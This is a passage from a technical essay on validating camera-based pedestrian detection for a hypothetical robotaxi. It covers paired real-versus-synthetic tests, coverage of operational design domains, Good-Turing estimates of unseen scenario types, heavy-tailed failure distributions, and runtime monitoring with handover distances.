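To answer that question, the developer needs pairs, each consisting of a real scene and a synthetic reconstruction of it. Suppose the robotaxi's developer has 100 pairs with one pedestrian in each scene. The detector misses ten real pedestrians and ten synthetic ones, but only one pair is in both groups:

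| | Found in simulation | Missed in simulation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found in reality | 81 | 9 | 90 |
| Missed in reality | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The miss rate is 10% both in simulation and in reality, and the two results agree in 82 of 100 pairs. Chance alone would produce the same agreement, since two unrelated tests that each fail 10% of the time agree in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of cases. The chance of a real miss is one in ten after a simulated miss and nine in 90, also 10%, after a simulated success. The simulation therefore provides no information about which scenes are dangerous, and a developer who fixed all ten simulated failures might fix only one real one.

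The equal totals are also only weak evidence that the underlying rates are equal. With nine disagreements in each direction, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about ±8 percentage points.

If nine of the ten misses were in common, the totals would be identical but the simulation would be useful. *Sim2Val* (2025) shows how to exploit such a correlation using a standard statistical technique, the control variate. In its simplest form, the estimate of the real miss rate is

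$$\hat p = \bar y_n + \beta\,(\bar x_N - \bar x_n)$$

where $\bar y_n$ and $\bar x_n$ are the real and simulated miss rates in the $n$ pairs, $\bar x_N$ is the simulated rate in a much larger set of scenes, and $\beta$ measures how closely real results follow simulated ones. With a correlation of $\rho$ and a very large simulated set, the variance shrinks to $1-\rho^2$ times its original value. Nine shared misses give a correlation of 0.89, so the developer needs only about a fifth as many real scenes for the same precision. One shared miss gives a correlation of exactly zero, and then a million simulated scenes add nothing.

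The pairs must be a random sample of the scenes the estimate is meant to cover. For example, pairs from dry nights cannot correct an estimate for rainy nights.

Few published studies report enough to fill in the table. Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped 235 studies, of which 132 made direct or matched comparisons between simulation and reality, but only eight reported pass/fail or disengagement rates. They ask for benchmarks that include the complete table of passes and failures.

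### Paired studies of perception

Building good pairs of real and synthetic scenes takes work. *DrivIng* (2026) provides a digital twin of a 6 by 4 km recording area and places virtual vehicles at the coordinates of the real ones. For each vehicle, it uses the model of the same class with the closest dimensions, so the shape or colour may still be wrong.

Cheng, Stöckel and Zhao (2024), in *Instance-Level Safety-Aware Fidelity of Synthetic Data and Its Calibration*, paired 90 images from KITTI, a public driving dataset, with synthetic versions and ran three detectors on them. They counted the objects that a detector found in only one image of a pair, ignoring objects too small to matter for safety. The method for making the images affected the count much more than tuning their contrast, brightness and sharpness did. After tuning, one detector gave 105 inconsistent results on images that imitated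 the CARLA simulator and 230 on images generated from depth maps. At the worst setting, the first figure was 123. The lowest count for any detector was more than one inconsistency per image.

The best setting also differed between detectors, so a simulator validated with one detector isn't automatically valid for another. Cheng and colleagues explain that realistic images don't guarantee validity, because similar pixels ensure similar outputs only if the difference is too small to change that particular network's response. They also tried a text-to-image model, but couldn't control the number and positions of the vehicles well enough to compare individual objects.

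A model can also give the same output for different reasons. In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) used 96 KITTI scenes, ten image generators and three models, which predicted the steering angle, the drivable area and the lane lines. For each image, software searched for a small pixel change that would shift the model's output by a set amount. The researchers treated the changed pixels as a map of the evidence behind the output and compared the maps for the real and synthetic images.

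In 426 of 2,880 cases (15%), the synthetic image ranked well for appearance and output but badly for evidence. This is not a rate of unsafe cases, because each ranking is relative to the other results in the same set. The correlations between agreement in output and agreement in evidence are more informative. On 60 further pairs from scenes that the generators had not trained on, they were between −0.07 and −0.02, so the two were almost unrelated.

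The study also shows that a closer visual match does not guarantee more similar model output. For the generator whose images best matched their targets, the drivable areas that the model marked in real and synthetic images had an overlap of only 0.38. The overlap was 0.58 for another generator, whose images were visibly wrong.

It is less clear how much to trust the evidence maps. Two ways of computing them gave different results about which generators were better for steering and lane lines, so Safaei and colleagues advise against using the maps to rank generators. An earlier paper, *Quantifying Fidelity* (2025), reported that tuning a generator with this measure improved the match, but the 2026 study retrained its generators and found no significant improvement. For now, the maps are useful for choosing scenes to inspect, and the table of shared misses is the better test of whether simulation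 predicts failures.

### What regulators ask of a simulation

The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks such rules. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must ensure their test environments, including virtual tools, meet strict credibility criteria.

Lambertenghi and colleagues report that earlier UN guidelines recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any extrapolation beyond the scenarios compared. The consumer testing body Euro NCAP also checks simulations against physical tests, but its procedure allows idealised perception, in which the driving software does not have to detect objects from realistic sensor data. A simulator that passes this check may be good enough for testing braking but useless as evidence of how well a pedestrian detector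 works.

A UN working group is also considering virtual tests as an optional alternative to physical ones in other regulations. GlobalAutoRegs lists credibility levels, uncertainties and safety margins among the unresolved issues. A developer therefore still has to propose how much disagreement between simulation and reality is acceptable, and justify that figure.

### Covering a scenario and admitting it as evidence

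Even a simulator that has passed such checks can produce individual runs that are worthless. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, propose a procedure for tests in driving world models and other interactive simulators. It records which conditions the tester requested, which ones appeared, and which ones appeared in a run that deserves to count. If $\Omega_{req}$ is the set of requested conditions and $\Omega_{valid}$ the set with at least one acceptable run, then

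$$C_{valid} = \frac{|\Omega_{valid}\cap\Omega_{req}|}{|\Omega_{req}|}$$

Suppose the robotaxi's developer requests 40 combinations, the simulator produces 34 of them, and 26 have an acceptable run. Coverage is then 65%, because only combinations with an acceptable run count. If the developer requests a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night and the simulator produces a daytime street with only cars, the run does not cover the requested combination. A crash after another driver plausibly fails to give way can count as a failure of the system, but an emergency stop caused by a gap in the virtual map cannot.

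Such artefacts can outnumber the real findings. Of 1,219 events from a traffic simulator, 690 were artefacts, 230 were valid failures and 299 were valid dangerous situations. When Cui and colleagues picked 100 events for coverage alone, they got 17 valid failures and 58 artefacts. Their selection rule picked 99 valid failures and no artefacts, with slightly lower coverage. This result was nearly guaranteed, because the rule penalises events already marked as likely artefacts. Labelling the events is the hard part. In a check of 141 events, the labels agreed exactly for only 41%, mainly because of disagreements over duplicates.

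In a second experiment, 304 of 360 requests produced a complete simulated drive. In one group of incomplete runs, the simulator left files but the planner never responded, so those runs provide no evidence about the planner's safety. Cui and colleagues do not present the 304 complete drives as evidence of visual realism. Their procedure removes bad runs, but the developer still needs the paired test because a plausible run can still show a pedestrian who is easier for the detector to find than a real one.

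### The circularity objection

Developers most want synthetic data for conditions they haven't recorded, but they have no real scenes from those conditions to pair with the synthetic ones. The robotaxi's developer can validate generated images of dry nights against 4,100 real ones, but has little need for more dry-night images. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that applying their results to scenarios without real data rests on an assumption they had not yet tested.

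Validating a simulation may take fewer real scenes than a full test if failures are reasonably common, but the method is least helpful at the low error rates that a safety claim needs. If the detector misses 1% of pedestrians, 60 pairs of real and simulated rainy-night scenes have a 55% chance of containing no real miss, and the developer then can't tell whether the simulation predicts misses.

Another option is to validate on nearby conditions. The developer could compare real and synthetic images for dry nights and for rainy days, then argue that the simulator handles both darkness and rain. But headlight glare on wet asphalt needs both at once, so neither comparison includes it. The developer can test the reasoning on a combination that the crew has recorded, such as rain at dusk. This means setting those recordings aside, predicting the miss rate from simulation, and checking the prediction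 against them. A wrong prediction would be a good reason to reject the extrapolation, while an accurate one would support it but not prove that it holds in full darkness.

The third reply is to validate physical effects instead of the detector's results. Xia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall*, did this for artificial rain from sprinklers on a test site. They measured the size and speed of the drops at 45 points in a 2.4 by 7.2 metre area and compared these measurements with about 10,000 samples of real rain. They also compared the number and brightness of lidar returns in the artificial rain with those recorded in real rain.

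Such measurements can expose large errors. Xia and colleagues cite an earlier project in which a rain facility set to 10, 25 and 50 mm/h delivered about 8.7, 17.4 and 31.2 mm/h. In another experiment they cite, lidar returns from a target fell as the rain got heavier but partly recovered at 120 mm/h. The experimenters attributed the recovery to changes in the nozzles and the resulting spray. A developer who trusted the settings might have concluded that the sensor works better in extreme rain.

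This reply weakens the circularity most, because a crew can measure rain, lamp brightness and reflections on an empty street without waiting for 300 pedestrians. But it works only for effects that someone thought to measure, and a neural network may respond to others. The measurements also have to match the ODD. The two best paths through Xia and colleagues' artificial rain were equivalent to rainfall of 8.3 and 11.5 mm/h, well above the robotaxi's limit of 2.5 mm/h.

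The robotaxi developer could collect real images of the missing combination at night on a wet test track with street lamps and mannequins, then reconstruct each scene synthetically to make pairs of real and synthetic images. Mannequins don't walk or dress like the public, so the pairs would be a better test of how rain and glare are rendered than of the variety of people.

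## Estimating what the domain description and the data have missed

The robotaxi's developer can record, generate or exclude rainy nights because somebody noticed that they were missing. The developer cannot do this for conditions nobody has noticed, but can estimate how often the car will meet something new and search recordings for conditions that are not on any list.

### Four kinds of gap inside the domain

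| What the developer missed | Example | Does a coverage score show it? |
|---|---|---|
| An attribute | Nobody recorded whether street lamps flicker, and the detector loses pedestrians under some of them | No |
| A value or an object class | The labels divide roads into dry and wet, with nothing for damp asphalt after a shower | No |
| A combination | The data include cyclists, rain and night, but no cyclist on a rainy night | Yes, if the score counts combinations of three |
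| A failure in a well-filled cell | The data include thousands of pedestrians on dry nights, but the detector misses those beside a lamp post | No |

Software can identify which combinations of the described features are missing from the data, so those gaps are known. In an example from *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023), the recordings contain one of the eight combinations of three yes/no features, so coverage is 12.5%. If a fourth yes/no feature also matters, coverage is really 6.25%, but a calculation that leaves it out still gives 12.5%.

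Missing attributes and values are harder because they can produce unknown unknowns, which are causes of failure that neither the people who defined the ODD nor those who designed the dataset anticipated. A permitted range can also be wrong. In the take-off example from *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, the speed limit excludes many heavy cargo aircraft. If the developers didn't intend this, they would discover the mistake only in operation.

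The lamp post comes from *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a 2018 talk by Philip Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years. The talk showed perception failures that depended on context, including a missed person next to a light pole and another in front of a dark vehicle. Failures like these often point to an attribute that nobody labelled. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman recalls an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data contained neither rain nor construction zones. The developers would have found an empty cell if they had labelled clothing colour, but without that label the misses looked like scattered errors.

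### ISO 21448's four areas

ISO 21448, the standard that covers harm from systems that work as built, sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the system handles them safely.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1 | Area 2 |
| Unknown | Area 4 | Area 3 |

The aim is to reduce both known and unknown unsafe scenarios. According to the software company itemis, developers address the known ones by improving the function, tightening the specification or restricting operation, and look for unknown ones through analysis, simulation and driving.

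In ISO (2022), a "triggering condition" is whatever sets off the dangerous reaction, such as glare. It exposes a weakness in the system's performance or specification that the developer may or may not know about. One of the standard's examples is an uncommon road sign that the specification leaves out.

An unknown scenario is different from an empty cell in a coverage table, because the developer knows about the empty cell and can plan a recording drive to fill it. The pedestrian beside the lamp post belongs in area 3 even though the cell for dry nights is full.

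Simulation can move scenarios from area 3 to area 2. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) generates layouts for a simulated navigation system and flags those in which the system breaks a safety limit. It describes each layout on a symbolic grid that can express clutter, narrow passages and hidden objects. The search can therefore find dangerous arrangements of these features, but not hazards that the grid cannot express, such as a flickering lamp.

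Betschinske and colleagues list exploratory driving and long-term fleet tests among the methods the standard recommends for judging the remaining risk from unknown scenarios. Driving is especially useful here because it exposes the car to unlisted conditions at their natural rate, so the developer can measure the total failure rate without identifying the causes.

*Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) starts from the American figure for 2016 of one death per 85 million miles. To be 95% confident of matching it, a developer needs 255 million miles without a death, 403 million with one, or 535 million with two. A thousand cars that each drive 200 miles a day would take about three and a half years to cover 255 million miles.

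That calculation assumes that failures are independent and occur at a constant rate. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) warns that software updates and changing surroundings can break both assumptions. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, writes that every update potentially invalidates earlier experience, in which case a developer who updates the software every week would never finish the test.

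### The Good-Turing estimate

A much smaller dataset is enough to estimate something narrower, the probability that the next encounter will be of a type new to the fleet.

Suppose the robotaxi fleet logs 50,000 encounters with road users. Reviewers assign each one to a type, such as "adult pushing a bicycle" or "child in an animal costume", and invent a new type whenever none fits. At the end, 100 types have occurred exactly once. With $f_1$ for the number of such types and $n$ for the number of encounters, the Good-Turing estimate is

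$$\hat M = \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{100}{50{,}000} = 0.2\%$$

or one encounter in 500.

*Just Wing It* (Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj, 2024) explains why this works. If we remove one encounter from the log and no others of its type remain, that encounter would have been new to someone who had seen only the rest. This is true of exactly those encounters whose type occurred once, so their share of the log estimates the chance that the next encounter will be of a new type. I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed the idea during their wartime work on the Enigma ciphers.

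If a fleet meets 20,000 road users a day, 0.2% means about 40 of them will be of a new type. The detector will handle most of these well. To estimate how often the dangerous ones will appear, the developer can count only dangerous types, as *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) does for "interesting" items. If four of the 100 one-off types caused a missed detection, the chance that the next encounter is with a new type that causes one is about 4 in 50,000, or one in 12,500. Because four is a small count, the true chance could easily be half or double this estimate.

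The estimate can also have a large relative error. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case mean squared error at about 0.61/$n$. For 50,000 encounters, this is a typical error of 0.35 percentage points, which is larger than the estimate itself. That figure applies to the least favourable distribution of types, and ordinary chance variation in a count of 100 would shift the estimate by only a few hundredths of a point. Still, an estimate of zero does not prove that nothing is missing. *On consistent estimation of the missing mass* (2018) reports that the relative error may never approach zero as data accumulate, although it does for certain distributions with many rare types.

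Unlike a coverage score, the estimate doesn't need a complete list of types beforehand, so it can include object classes that nobody foresaw. But it leaves out any differences that the reviewers don't record. For example, if they ignore the lamps, they will count an encounter under a flickering lamp as familiar.

### How finely to draw the types

The answer depends heavily on what counts as a type. The figures below are illustrative, for the same 50,000 encounters.

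| Description of each encounter | Types that occur once | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Object class | 0 | 0% |
| Class, clothing and posture | 100 | 0.2% |
| Also street, weather and direction of movement | 9,000 | 18% |
| Every visible detail | 50,000 | 100% |

*Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) measured a related effect with wearable motion sensors. Blind-spot mass is the share of future use that falls in states with fewer than a chosen number of examples. The researchers divided 1,533 short recordings into 14 activities, then into 44 states by adding the sensor's tilt, and then into 78 by adding the intensity of movement. The blind-spot mass rose with each finer division.

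When Pal and colleagues divided a second sensor dataset even more finely, about 95% of use fell in states with fewer than five examples. The figure was also about 95% for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis. They take this agreement as evidence of a general property of machine learning. That conclusion seems too strong, because anyone can reach 95% by dividing a small dataset finely enough. They also calculated the percentages from observed frequencies, which give every unseen state a probability of zero, so the results are not really Good-Turing estimates.

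A useful division puts two encounters in the same type if the detector handles them about equally well. The developer can check this by comparing miss rates within a type. The developer should fix the division before anyone sees the estimate, because merging types afterwards can produce almost any number.

### Why correlated drives break the estimate

The formula assumes independent encounters. If the developer counts camera frames instead of encounters, one man carrying a ladder might appear in a hundred of them. Hardly any type then occurs only once, so the estimate falls to nearly zero regardless of how many types the fleet has not yet encountered. Pananjady and colleagues prove that, for a sequence that tends to repeat its last value, the estimate can be close to zero while unseen types account for at least three quarters of the probability.

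For each encounter, their correction leaves out a window of time around it and checks whether the same type occurs anywhere else in the data. Suppose the fleet meets 40 people in skeleton costumes, all on 31 October. The ordinary formula treats the costume as a familiar type with 40 examples. With a window that covers the whole day, all 40 encounters count as discoveries, and the estimate rises from 0.2% to (100 + 40) / 50,000, or 0.28%.

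The window has to be longer than the conditions last. A one-day window is enough for Halloween, but snow can lie for weeks, and three months of driving contain few separate spells of it. If the crew recorded only in summer, no window length helps, because the estimate applies only to more driving of the same kind.

### Grouping traffic scenarios without a list

Software can also form the scenario types itself. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network trained on 9,841 three-second scenarios from the highD motorway recordings. The network compresses the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles into 64 numbers, then assigns the scenario to the nearest of a set of learned examples. The researchers built catalogues of 64, 128 and 253 categories.

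They then asked how many scenarios a dataset needs for 95% confidence that it contains every category, including one hypothetical unseen category.

| Frequency of the unseen category | 64 categories | 128 categories | 253 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

Most of the table follows from the rule that finding a category of frequency $p$ with 95% confidence takes about $3/p$ independent scenarios. A category with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 therefore needs about 300,000 scenarios, whichever catalogue is used. The jump to 29,986 in the top row probably comes from a known category with a single example, since 3 × 9,841 is about 29,500. By this standard, the training set was large enough only for the coarsest catalogue and the most common unseen category.

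The developer has to choose the frequency of the unseen category, whereas Good-Turing estimates the total probability of unseen types from the data. The catalogue also cannot identify a new type, because the network assigns every scenario to the nearest existing category. A developer could flag scenarios that the network reconstructs poorly, but its reconstruction error was more than ten times higher on the test scenarios than on the training ones, so many ordinary scenarios would be flagged as new. Because the inputs are only positions and speeds, the method cannot reveal anything about light, weather or clothing.

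### Searching images and fleet recordings

For a camera-based detector, the search has to start from images. The algorithm that finds systematic weaknesses along predefined dimensions needs someone to name those dimensions first, such as weather or clothing. An open search uses a neural network to turn each pedestrian's image into features, groups similar images, and compares the groups' miss rates. A person then looks at the groups with the highest miss rates and tries to name what their images share.

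Some groups will have high miss rates by chance. Suppose the detector missed 12 of 3,000 pedestrians at night, and the software divides the 3,000 into 50 groups of 60. Even if every group is equally difficult, about one group will contain two or more misses, a rate of at least 3.3% against an average of 0.4%. The developer should treat such a group as a hypothesis and test it on new images. If the shared feature is a lamp post, 300 new pedestrians beside lamp posts would produce about ten misses at the higher rate and about one at the average rate. If the test confirms the weakness, the developer adds "beside a lamp post" as a new label.

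A fleet records far more than anyone can label, so each car needs rules for what to save. It might keep the moments when the lidar measures a solid object where the camera detects nothing, when the car brakes hard, or when a person intervenes. Koopman's 2018 talk presents Hologram, a tool for testing a perception network on a fleet's stored data, but gives no error rates. Rules like these all depend on some sign of a problem in the sensor data or the driving, so they would not save a recording in which the camera and the lidar both miss a pedestrian who then steps back onto the kerb.

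Recordings of human driving can also miss problems that appear when a car is driven differently. Koopman, Kane and Black describe a hypothetical emergency braking system that works badly in tight curves. People slow down before such curves, so years of their driving might not reveal the problem, but an automated car that takes the curves faster would encounter it.

Simulation can't replace this search. It can repeat a rare event thousands of times, but Koopman, Kane and Black point out that it doesn't reduce the miles needed to observe the event first. However, ordinary cars with recording equipment can drive those miles.

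### The heavy-tail argument

Finding and fixing surprises improves safety only if the same kinds of surprise would otherwise have come back. Koopman's 2018 talk compares two imaginary worlds in which a car meets one unsafe surprise every million miles.

| | Few kinds | Many rare kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Distance between surprises of one kind | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
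| Kinds met in a billion test miles | Nearly all, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Distance between surprises after fixing those met | Very long, with luck | 1.01 million miles |

In the second world, the developer meets about 1,000 surprises, fixes every one, and improves the rate by 1%. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed because each rare kind of surprise is negligible, but together the rare kinds make up much of the total. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), which also presents Koopman's argument, concludes that test driving and fixing each failure may never be enough for acceptable safety.

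A developer can use the Good-Turing estimate to tell which case is closer to the truth. With 100 kinds of surprise, almost none would occur exactly once in a billion miles, so the estimated chance that the next surprise is of a new kind is close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises would be of kinds seen only once, and the estimate is 99%. A developer who keeps a careful log of surprises can therefore predict how much fixing the logged surprises will help.

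Real surprises are probably a mixture of common and rare kinds. If half of all surprises come from 50 fairly common kinds and half from 50,000 very rare ones, a billion miles of testing and fixing doubles the average distance between surprises to about 2.02 million miles. The next billion raises it only to 2.04 million. A developer who extrapolated from the first billion miles would greatly overestimate the improvement from the second.

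The evidence that the tail is this heavy is still indirect, and Koopman puts a question mark after the phrase on his slide. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* that one heavy-tailed formula fits the behaviour of both human-driven and automated vehicles. That finding is about how vehicles move, so it doesn't show how many kinds of object or scene confuse a detector.

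Koopman, Kane and Black add that surprises may occur together. On Halloween, unfamiliar costumes appear on streets across a city on the same evening, and a blizzard affects every car there. A developer who plans to fix each problem after it first appears may face dozens of cases before the fix is ready.

### How developers answer

The original answer was to collect more data. In a later essay, Koopman writes that companies have realised, after spending tens of billions of dollars, that there are too many rare cases to catch them all. More driving helps little in the second world, where even 100 billion miles would leave about 37% of the kinds unseen.

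A better answer is that a fix can cover more than the case that prompted it. Tech Brew (2026) reports an interviewee's view that end-to-end models give vehicles the flexibility to work through scenarios they have never seen. If the 100,000 kinds formed families of 50, and fixing one member fixed the whole family, a billion test miles would raise the distance between surprises from 1 million to about 1.65 million miles. With families of 500, it would rise to nearly 150 million. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how far a fix generalises, which developers can test by retraining on some members of a family and testing on others.

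Koopman doubts that fixes generalise so well. A stop sign on a post and one held by a construction worker look similar but require different behaviour, because the car must stay stopped for the second until the worker turns the sign. He also cites a March 2026 report that efforts to train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses had not worked. He suspects that end-to-end learning makes bad behaviour harder to correct.

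Kodiak, which develops self-driving trucks, argues that rigour comes more from precise insights gained in testing and simulation than from the largest fleets. It estimates collision rates with a probabilistic risk assessment, which also identifies the main scenarios and failure modes. Kodiak can use these results to direct effort to the most harmful of the identified scenarios, but its estimate still needs an allowance for scenarios that were not identified.

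Robotaxi companies also rely on people who assist the cars remotely. Koopman considers this a sensible way to handle surprises that nobody can list in advance, provided there are enough assistants when a power cut leaves many cars needing help at once. Each car must also detect that it needs help, and he warns that learned models tend to be overconfident in such situations.

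## Checking in operation whether the declared conditions still hold

A car can call for help or stop only after it has detected a reason to. A runtime monitor compares current conditions with those the ODD permits and triggers a response when they stop matching. The third premise of the perception claim, that the system operates only inside the ODD, depends on this monitor.

ISO 34503 calls the present conditions around the vehicle the current operational domain. The standard's scope excludes monitoring requirements, so it gives no figure for how accurate or how fast a monitor must be. Under one clause, the vehicle or a human dispatcher is still expected to compare current conditions with the ODD and to forecast an approaching boundary "with sufficient time buffer", but the developer has to work out how much time is sufficient.

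The same clause tells authors to define attributes so that the system can detect whether it is still within them. A good test of a draft ODD is whether someone can name the instrument that checks each row. ISO also lets a safety operator or dispatcher do the monitoring during trials. The results of those trials show only how the person and the software performed together, so they no longer support the third premise once the developer removes that person.

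### Conditions that separate instruments can check

The table goes through the attributes of the imaginary robotaxi's ODD.

| Attribute | Possible check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zone and road type | Satellite position, motion sensors and map | Position errors between tall buildings; an outdated map |
| Own speed | Wheel sensors | Slipping wheels |
| Day, night and low sun | Clock and position, which give the sun's angle; light sensor | A clock cannot detect a dark storm |
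| Working street lamps | Light sensor; the city's fault reports | Shop windows also light the street |
| Rain | Roof gauge, weather feed, wiper signal, lidar | Delay, and units other than mm/h |
| Fog | Distance at which the sensors detect mapped landmarks | Few city streets offer a view of 300 metres |
| Ice | Thermometer; wheel slip | The wheels slip only once the car is on the ice |
| Wind | Weather feed; steering corrections | Gusts between buildings |
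| Roadworks, standing water, a police officer directing traffic | Cameras and lidar; official notices of planned works | The check relies on perception |

A monitor can check most of the scenery attributes from the vehicle's position and a map, but satellite positioning is least reliable in some of the places where a robotaxi operates. ISO's taxonomy includes "interference zones", such as streets between tall buildings or under dense foliage. If the position can be wrong by 15 metres, the monitor can't use it alone to tell a permitted street from a forbidden slip road 10 metres away.

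Light is easier to check. Software can calculate the sun's height and direction for any street at any minute, so the route planner can apply the robotaxi's rule about low sun on wet roads before the car sets out. A light sensor can detect changes that this calculation doesn't cover, such as the darkness of a thunderstorm at noon.

Rain is harder to check because most of the available signals measure something else. A weather feed averages over a wide area and may be several minutes old. The wipers respond to any water on the windscreen, including spray from a lorry after the rain has stopped. A lidar picks up phantom points from nearby droplets, but the developer has to calibrate the number of these points against a rain gauge.

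Even the roof gauge in the robotaxi's ODD has a delay, because the limit of 2.5 mm/h applies to a one-minute average. If rain at 6 mm/h starts suddenly on a dry day, the average takes 25 seconds to reach the limit. At 35 km/h, the car drives about 240 metres in that time while still formally inside its ODD, so the developer has to test the detector in bursts like this as well as in steady light rain.

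Measurement error also reduces the range of permitted conditions in which the car can drive. If the gauge can read 20% too low, the monitor must act at a reading of 2.0 mm/h to catch every true value of 2.5 mm/h. If the gauge can also read 20% too high, the car will sometimes stop in rain of only 1.7 mm/h. A more accurate gauge would let the car drive in more of the weather that its ODD permits.

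Aircraft have an advantage in checking these conditions because their navigation instruments can measure all six parameters of the runway detector's landing cone without the camera. This check is independent of the detector, but it covers only geometry and cannot reveal sensor noise, so developers also use learned models that examine the image itself for unfamiliar input.

### Conditions that only perception can detect

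Unlike the other rows of the table, the last row describes a condition that the monitor can fail to detect for the same reason that the ODD excludes it. Suppose the ODD excludes streets where a police officer directs traffic, because the car cannot follow hand signals. To detect that it has left the ODD, the car has to recognise the officer. If its detector finds a person but misses the uniform and the gestures, the monitor receives a report of an ordinary pedestrian, which the ODD permits, and the car drives on.

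Flooding poses a similar problem. The ODD permits standing water up to 1 cm deep, but a camera image shows only a shiny surface, and a deep puddle over a blocked drain looks much like a shallow one. Official notices help with planned roadworks, but not with cones that a crew put out ten minutes ago or moved after filing the notice. Waymo's driverless cars have entered a construction closure.

A second detector that shares the first one's camera helps less than its own miss rate suggests. Suppose two detectors each miss 5% of roadworks. If their misses were independent, together they would miss only 0.25%. But suppose each misses 41% in glare, which occurs 10% of the time, and 1% otherwise. Each still misses 5% on average, but even if their misses are independent within each condition, together they miss 0.1 × 0.41² + 0.9 × 0.01², or about 1.7%, nearly seven times as many. In glare alone,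 together they miss about 17%. A lidar or radar would be a better second source than another neural network that processes the same images.

A detailed map can also provide a partly independent check. *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, 2022) describes a method that matches the lane markings and landmarks a car detects against those on its map. A Bayesian network, a model of how probabilities depend on one another, then combines the result with what earlier tests showed about failures in known conditions. Sun tested the method in a simulator and on data from real driving.

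An invented example shows why the earlier tests matter. Suppose the detected lanes disagree with the map 90% of the time when lane detection has failed, and 5% of the time when it is working. On an overcast day, when tests put the chance of failure at 1%, a disagreement raises it to

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.05} \approx 15\%$$

In low sun, the chance of failure was 20% in the tests, and the same disagreement raises it to about 82%. A monitor that ignored the sun would respond to the disagreement the same way in both conditions, so it would stop either too often on overcast days or too rarely in glare.

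The map may be wrong, for instance after a crew has repainted the lanes. This is a limited drawback, since a car whose ODD requires mapped streets should be cautious wherever the street has changed. But the method can check only things that are on a map, which excludes police officers.

### Foreseeable and sudden exits

The edge of the geofence, the time of sunset and a tunnel on the route are known before departure, so the best response to these exits from the operational design domain is to choose another route or not to set out. Forecast rain is less certain, but the developer can still keep the car near places where it can wait.

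Other exits happen without warning, for example when a cloudburst starts or a water main bursts. ISO lists three responses to an imminent exit. The system can ask a person to take over, switch to a restricted mode with lower performance, or move to a "minimal risk condition", which usually means stopping.

The request works only if somebody in the vehicle is ready to drive. That is the case for a Level 3 motorway feature but not for the robotaxi, whose passengers may be asleep or have no licence.

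A restricted mode can keep the car inside its ODD if the document has a rule for it. When light rain starts, the robotaxi slows to 35 km/h and stays within its limits. When the rain passes 2.5 mm/h, the car is outside its ODD at any speed. Slowing down still makes a crash less severe, but the developer has no tested claim about the detector in those conditions.

A car that leaves its ODD can avoid driving further only by stopping at once, which can be the most dangerous choice. A car that stops in a motorway lane in fog, for example, may be hit from behind. If it instead continues at 15 m/s to the next safe place, 2 km away, it drives outside its ODD for more than two minutes. The developer therefore needs evidence of how perception behaves just beyond the ODD's limits. ISO asks for tests inside the ODD, across its boundary and outside it, including tests to confirm that the system will not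 start where it should not operate.

Rain that hovers around the limit could make the car stop and restart every few minutes. A stricter condition for restarting, such as ten minutes below 1.5 mm/h, prevents this.

Suppose cars in a fleet suddenly leave their ODD 100 times a day. In 98 of these cases, the car detects the exit and stops within 40 seconds, which adds up to about 65 minutes outside the ODD at most. In the other two, the monitor misses the change and the car keeps driving for 20 minutes each time, which adds 40 minutes. The developer has to include the errors made during all this time in the total error rate.

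### How much road a handover takes

For a car that asks its driver to take over and then stops if the driver does not respond, the distance from the first detectable sign of trouble to standstill is

$$d = v\,(t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{handover}}) + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where $v$ is the speed and $a$ the deceleration. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), with one second to detect the condition, ten seconds to hand over and braking at 4 m/s², this is 30 + 300 + 112.5 metres, or about 440 metres.

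| Case | Detection | Handover | Braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, constant speed during the request | 30 m | 300 m | 112 m | About 440 m |
| Motorway, slowing by 1 m/s² during the request | 30 m | 250 m | 50 m | 330 m |
| Robotaxi at 50 km/h, nobody to take over | 14 m | None | 24 m | 38 m |

The vehicle covers most of the distance during the handover, so better brakes would hardly reduce the total. Slowing gently as soon as the request begins reduces it by 110 metres. The robotaxi stops in the shortest distance because it has no handover, but a stop within 38 metres will usually leave it in a traffic lane.

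Suppose the motorway car's sensors can recognise a flooded stretch from 200 metres away. The car would have to drive at about 56 km/h or slower to finish the whole sequence before reaching the water. At 108 km/h, it would reach the water less than seven seconds after the flood came into range, with the handover still in progress.

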